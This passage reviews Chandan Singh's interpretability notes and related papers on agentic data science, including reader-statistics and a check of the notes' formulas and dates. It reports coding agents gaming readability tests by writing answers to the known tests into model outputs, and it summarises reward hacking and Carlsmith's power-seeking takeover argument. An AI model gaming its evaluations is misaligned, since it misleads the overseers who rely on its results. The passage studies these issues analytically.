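Singh and colleagues made the general case for this work in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), arguing that language models can describe complicated patterns in plain language and let people ask follow-up questions. The main problems they name are that models may invent their explanations and are expensive to run. In the notes, Singh highlights the paper's emphasis on using language models to explain datasets, for example by describing how two collections of text differ.

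The worry about invented explanations has proved justified. In the SASC experiments, a quarter of GPT-3's summaries were wrong without a check, and the check removed only about half of the errors. Generative causal testing is a stronger check, but it requires new brain scans.

Cost has become less of an obstacle, at least for research. Singh and colleagues estimate that someone could repeat the Claude Code experiments in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) with three months of a $100 subscription. The evidence for interactive explanations is weaker. The *transformers* page lists interviews in which people who make high-stakes decisions said they would like to question a model in conversation, but this doesn't show that doing so would improve their decisions.

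### Models for AI agents to read

Singh's 2026 papers are about AI agents that analyse data on their own. One danger is that an agent finds what it was asked to look for. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), by Rewolinski, Singh and colleagues, proposes two tests for an agent that answers a research question on a scale from 0 to 100. The agent's average over many runs should be above 50 for the answer to count as a yes. Its answers should also differ from those it gives when the data are pure noise. An agent that averages 80 on both real data and noise passes the first test but fails the second, so its conclusion may have nothing to do with the data.

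For *Agentic-imodels*, Singh and colleagues changed the tools instead. Packages such as imodels print their models for people to read, and they wanted models that an agent could read easily. To measure this, they show a language model only the printed text of a fitted model and ask how that fitted model behaves. For example, given the equation y = 2.98·x0 + 1.97·x1 + 0.03·x2 + 0.01, the language model might have to work out the prediction when x0 is 2 and the other inputs are 0, which is 5.97. There are 200 such tests, and a fitted model's score is the share that the language model gets right.

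A coding agent, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, then designs new kinds of model. It edits the code, measures accuracy on 65 datasets and readability on 43 of the tests, and repeats the process, usually for 50 to 200 rounds. Singh and colleagues kept the other 157 tests hidden from the agent and used them to check the results.

TabPFN, a transformer for tables, was the most accurate of the existing models, but the language model passed only 17% of the hidden tests with it. The language model passed 69% with ordinary linear regression, which was much less accurate. HingeEBM, one of the new models, was nearly as accurate as TabPFN and reached 71%. A small tree with hierarchical shrinkage reached 66%. FIGS did badly on readability, even when limited to 8 or 20 rules.

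Part of the improvement comes from how the new models are printed. HingeEBM prints a simplified equation but predicts with a more precise one, so what the agent reads isn't exactly the model. In the 2019 definition's terms, this gives up some descriptive accuracy for relevancy. It also makes a readable model harder to distinguish from a post hoc explanation. The tests limit the problem, since many of them compare the language model's answer with the fitted model's actual predictions.

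Some of the coding agents cheated by writing answers to the 43 known tests into the printed text, most often when Codex ran at its highest effort setting. The cheating showed up on the hidden tests, where those models scored much lower.

In a final test, Singh and colleagues gave ten of the new models to four agents and had them analyse 13 datasets that human experts had already analysed. GPT-4o graded the agents' work against the experts'. The average grade rose by 73% for GitHub's Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 47% for Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 32% for Claude Code and 8% for Codex. Grades changed little when the researchers pointed the agents to the original imodels package instead. Codex, the strongest agent, gained least, so the benefit may be smaller for the more capable agents released since.

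## How the notes are used, and how far to rely on them

There is little public evidence of how many people read Singh's notes. The best figures are for the GitHub repository, which has a modest, slowly growing following.

### Stars, forks and links

GitHub users can star a repository, which bookmarks it, or fork it, which makes a copy under their own username. The table gives the counts for the notes and, where available, for imodels.

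| Date | Notes: stars | Notes: forks | imodels: stars | imodels: forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 541 | 104 | | |
| Autumn 2024 (probably) | 554 | 107 | 1,400 | 122 |
| About August 2025 | 598 | 107 | | |
| August 2026 | 620 | 104 | 1,600 | 141 |

The May 2024 and August 2025 figures come from Ecosyste.ms. The autumn 2024 figures come from a copy of csinva's GitHub profile, and the latest come from the same profile on an unofficial GitHub mirror. The notes gained 79 stars in 27 months, or about three a month, while the number of forks did not grow.

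A star shows only that someone with a GitHub account wanted to bookmark the repository. That person may never have read the notes, or may have wanted something else, such as the slides. Singh has also tagged the repository "jekyll-themes" (Jekyll is a program that turns markdown files into a website), so some people may have starred or forked it as a template for their own site. But these numbers leave out people who read the notes on the website, which doesn't require an account. The readership could be much larger or smaller than 620.

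Links to the notes from course pages, reading lists or papers are hard to find. Ecosyste.ms indexes "awesome lists", which are collections of links that GitHub users maintain, but its 2024 page for the repository shows no list that includes it. A link there would be weak evidence of outside interest anyway, because Singh's profile mentions contributions to three lists on interpretability, and Singh could have added it.

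### A copied page

The clearest case of reuse is the older copy of *interpretability* on another person's site. The top of the page doesn't credit Singh, and the text keeps the sentence beginning "The definition of interpretability I find most useful", so "I" appears to refer to the site's owner.

Ecosyste.ms lists the repository's licence as MIT, a standard open-source licence. It lets anyone copy, change, republish or sell the material if they keep the copyright notice and licence text with any substantial part of it. It doesn't require a byline on every page, and a notice elsewhere in the site's files might be enough. The copy shows that at least one person republished the notes, though this could be a side effect of forking the whole site.

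Copying also hides whose opinion a comment expresses. Under FIGS, both versions include the comment "very nice results for generalization + disentanglement". Singh helped develop FIGS, but the entry credits it to "tan et al. 2022", so the comment looks independent even on Singh's own site, and more so on someone else's. The results were also more mixed than the comment suggests, as the figures for abdominal injuries showed.

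### The 2019 paper and the software

There is more evidence that people use Singh's papers and software than that they use his notes. imodels has more than twice as many GitHub stars as the notes, although a star doesn't show that someone has run the software. Follow-up research, such as the 2023 paper on random forests that built on hierarchical shrinkage, is better evidence.

The 2019 paper by Murdoch, Singh and colleagues is among the survey papers in *Awesome-explainable-AI*, a public reading list reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, and researchers were still using its three criteria in 2026. Another overview of the field, The Gradient's *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, instead takes its categories from Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which it calls the best paper for understanding the different definitions. The definitions section of Singh's page doesn't include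 Lipton's paper.

Citations are also a limited measure of use. They show that other researchers know of a paper, but many authors cite a review in passing for a definition. They don't measure use of the notes, since someone can cite the 2019 paper without having seen the website.

### What the notes offer on AI safety

The April 2024 copy of *interpretability* ends with a short section on AI safety. Singh first gives a definition of artificial general intelligence from a prize competition: AI that can fully replace human labour, or that has a comparably large impact. Singh then lists the five topics of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues:

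- Distributional shift: a system should cope, or at least fail gracefully, when conditions differ from those in training.
- Safe exploration: a system that learns by trial and error should do so without catastrophic errors.
- Side effects: a system should not cause harm that its designers forgot to penalise.
- Reward hacking: a system should not cheat on its measure of success, as a cleaning robot would if it switched off its camera so that it saw no mess.
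- Scalable oversight: a system should be able to learn tasks for which human feedback is very expensive.

The longest entry is on Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, that make plans, and that understand what gaining power would allow them to do. The argument has six steps:

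1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

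Singh reports the steps correctly but leaves out Carlsmith's probabilities, so the list can read like a prediction. Carlsmith gave the steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% by 2070, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. Carlsmith therefore thought steps 3 and 5 more likely to be false than true, even if the earlier ones held. The product of the six probabilities is about 5%, an estimate that Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%.

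The last entry divides alignment into outer alignment, which means choosing a training objective that matches what people want, and inner alignment, which means making sure the trained system pursues that objective. Singh adds that the system shouldn't use shortcuts, so the skin-cancer network that relied on coloured patches would count as an inner alignment failure. Many safety researchers use "inner alignment failure" more narrowly, to mean that a system has learned a goal of its own.

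The *transformers* note has more material relevant to safety, though it isn't labelled that way. Besides the papers on whether written reasoning is faithful, Singh lists a method by Burns and colleagues (2022) for telling whether a statement is true from a model's internal activity, without any labelled examples. In another method, researchers turn a word such as "love" into a vector, a list of numbers, and add it to the model's internal activity to steer what it writes. Singh also covers ways to make a model forget something, such as training it to do worse on the examples it should forget or to answer "I don't know".

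Both April 2024 copies lack entries on several major subjects: models that pretend to be aligned during training, AI control (how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned), testing new models for dangerous capabilities before release, and government regulation. The *transformers* page includes an early paper on splitting a model's internal activity into meaningful parts, but not the sparse autoencoder work that made this approach popular in safety research in 2023.

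### Entries checked against the papers

Singh's prose descriptions are usually right, but his formulas and dates are less reliable. The entries below are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

The worst mistake is in the entry on integrated gradients, a 2017 method for scoring how much each pixel contributed to a network's output. The method gradually changes a baseline, such as a black image, into the real image. Along the way, it measures each pixel's gradient, which is how fast the output changes as that pixel changes. A pixel's score is its average gradient times the difference between its real and baseline values.

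Singh describes this roughly correctly in words, but then gives the formula for a single input as the integral, from the baseline to x, of (x − x′) · (f(x) − f(x′)). There is no gradient in it. With baseline b, the correct formula is:

score = (x − b) × ∫₀¹ f′(b + α(x − b)) dα = f(x) − f(b)

Suppose the output is x squared, the baseline is 0 and x is 3. The score should be 9, the full change in the output, but Singh's formula gives 33.75.

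Singh also writes that with two features the result is not simply f(x) − f(baseline), because both features change at once. This is true of each feature's score, but the scores do add up to f(x) − f(baseline). For example, if the output is a times b and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (2, 3), each feature gets a score of 3, and the total of 6 equals the change in the output.

Two other formulas are wrong:

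- Singh correctly describes permutation importance as the increase in a model's error after someone shuffles one feature's values. The formula under it subtracts one average outcome from another and doesn't measure error at all.
- Softplus is a smooth version of a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Singh gives it as 1 + exp(x), but it should be the logarithm of that. For an input of 10, the right answer is just over 10, and Singh's version gives about 22,000.

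Singh gives the correct formula for the H-statistic, which measures how strongly two features interact. It compares the joint effect of the two features on the average prediction with the sum of their separate effects. But he doesn't mention that each effect must first be shifted to average zero. Without this step, a model that only adds two features can appear to have an interaction.

Some dates in the notes are wrong. Singh correctly dates the original GPT to 2018 but gives the same year for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019. He also misdates *Hierarchical Shrinkage*, a paper he co-wrote, giving 2021 where his GitHub profile gives 2022 for the conference version. The *interpretability* page lists the study by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici twice, once with Aaron Fisher's first name in place of his surname. A "singh" in the notes isn't always Chandan Singh. For example, *Programs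 as Black-Box Explanations* (2016) is by Sameer Singh, another machine-learning researcher.

The entry on GPT-3 is mostly right. Singh gives it 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), 96 layers, and 96 attention heads per layer with 128 dimensions each. These figures are consistent: the heads make the model 96 × 128 = 12,288 numbers wide, and a standard transformer layer has about 12 times the square of its width in parameters, so 96 layers have about 174 billion. But GPT-3 alternates between dense attention, where each word can draw on all the earlier ones, and sparse attention, where it can draw on only some of them. Singh wrongly writes that it replaces dense attention with sparse attention.

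Other short entries are accurate. Singh writes that developers should increase a model's size and its training data by the same factor, citing Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model. This matches the paper's recommendation to double both when computing power quadruples. The entry on DARE, the method for merging models, also has the right scaling formula.

Some entries are accurate because they repeat the paper's own words. In the entry on Kaur and colleagues' study of data scientists, Singh writes that "few of our participants" could accurately describe the charts. That sentence comes from the abstract of the study, which Singh did not run. Entries like this are a reliable guide to what the researchers concluded, but they don't show that Singh checked the conclusion. Anyone who quotes them risks crediting Singh with someone else's words.

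### One author and few corrections

Ecosyste.ms lists 416 commits (saved sets of changes) to the repository, all under versions of Singh's name. It also lists four issues (questions or problem reports), each from a different person, and no pull requests, the usual way for outsiders to propose changes on GitHub. These counts are older than the August 2025 star count, so there may have been pull requests since.

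Readers may have noticed mistakes despite the lack of pull requests, because they may see little reason to correct someone's personal notes, or may email Singh instead. But mistakes can last, as with the wrong date for *Hierarchical Shrinkage*, which was in the older version of the page, probably from 2022, and was still there in April 2024.

Singh does not present the notes as a systematic review, so a paper's absence is little indication of its importance, as the missing Lipton paper shows. The notes are most useful for finding papers and getting a first idea of what each is about. Readers should check the original paper before using a formula, date or experimental result from the notes.
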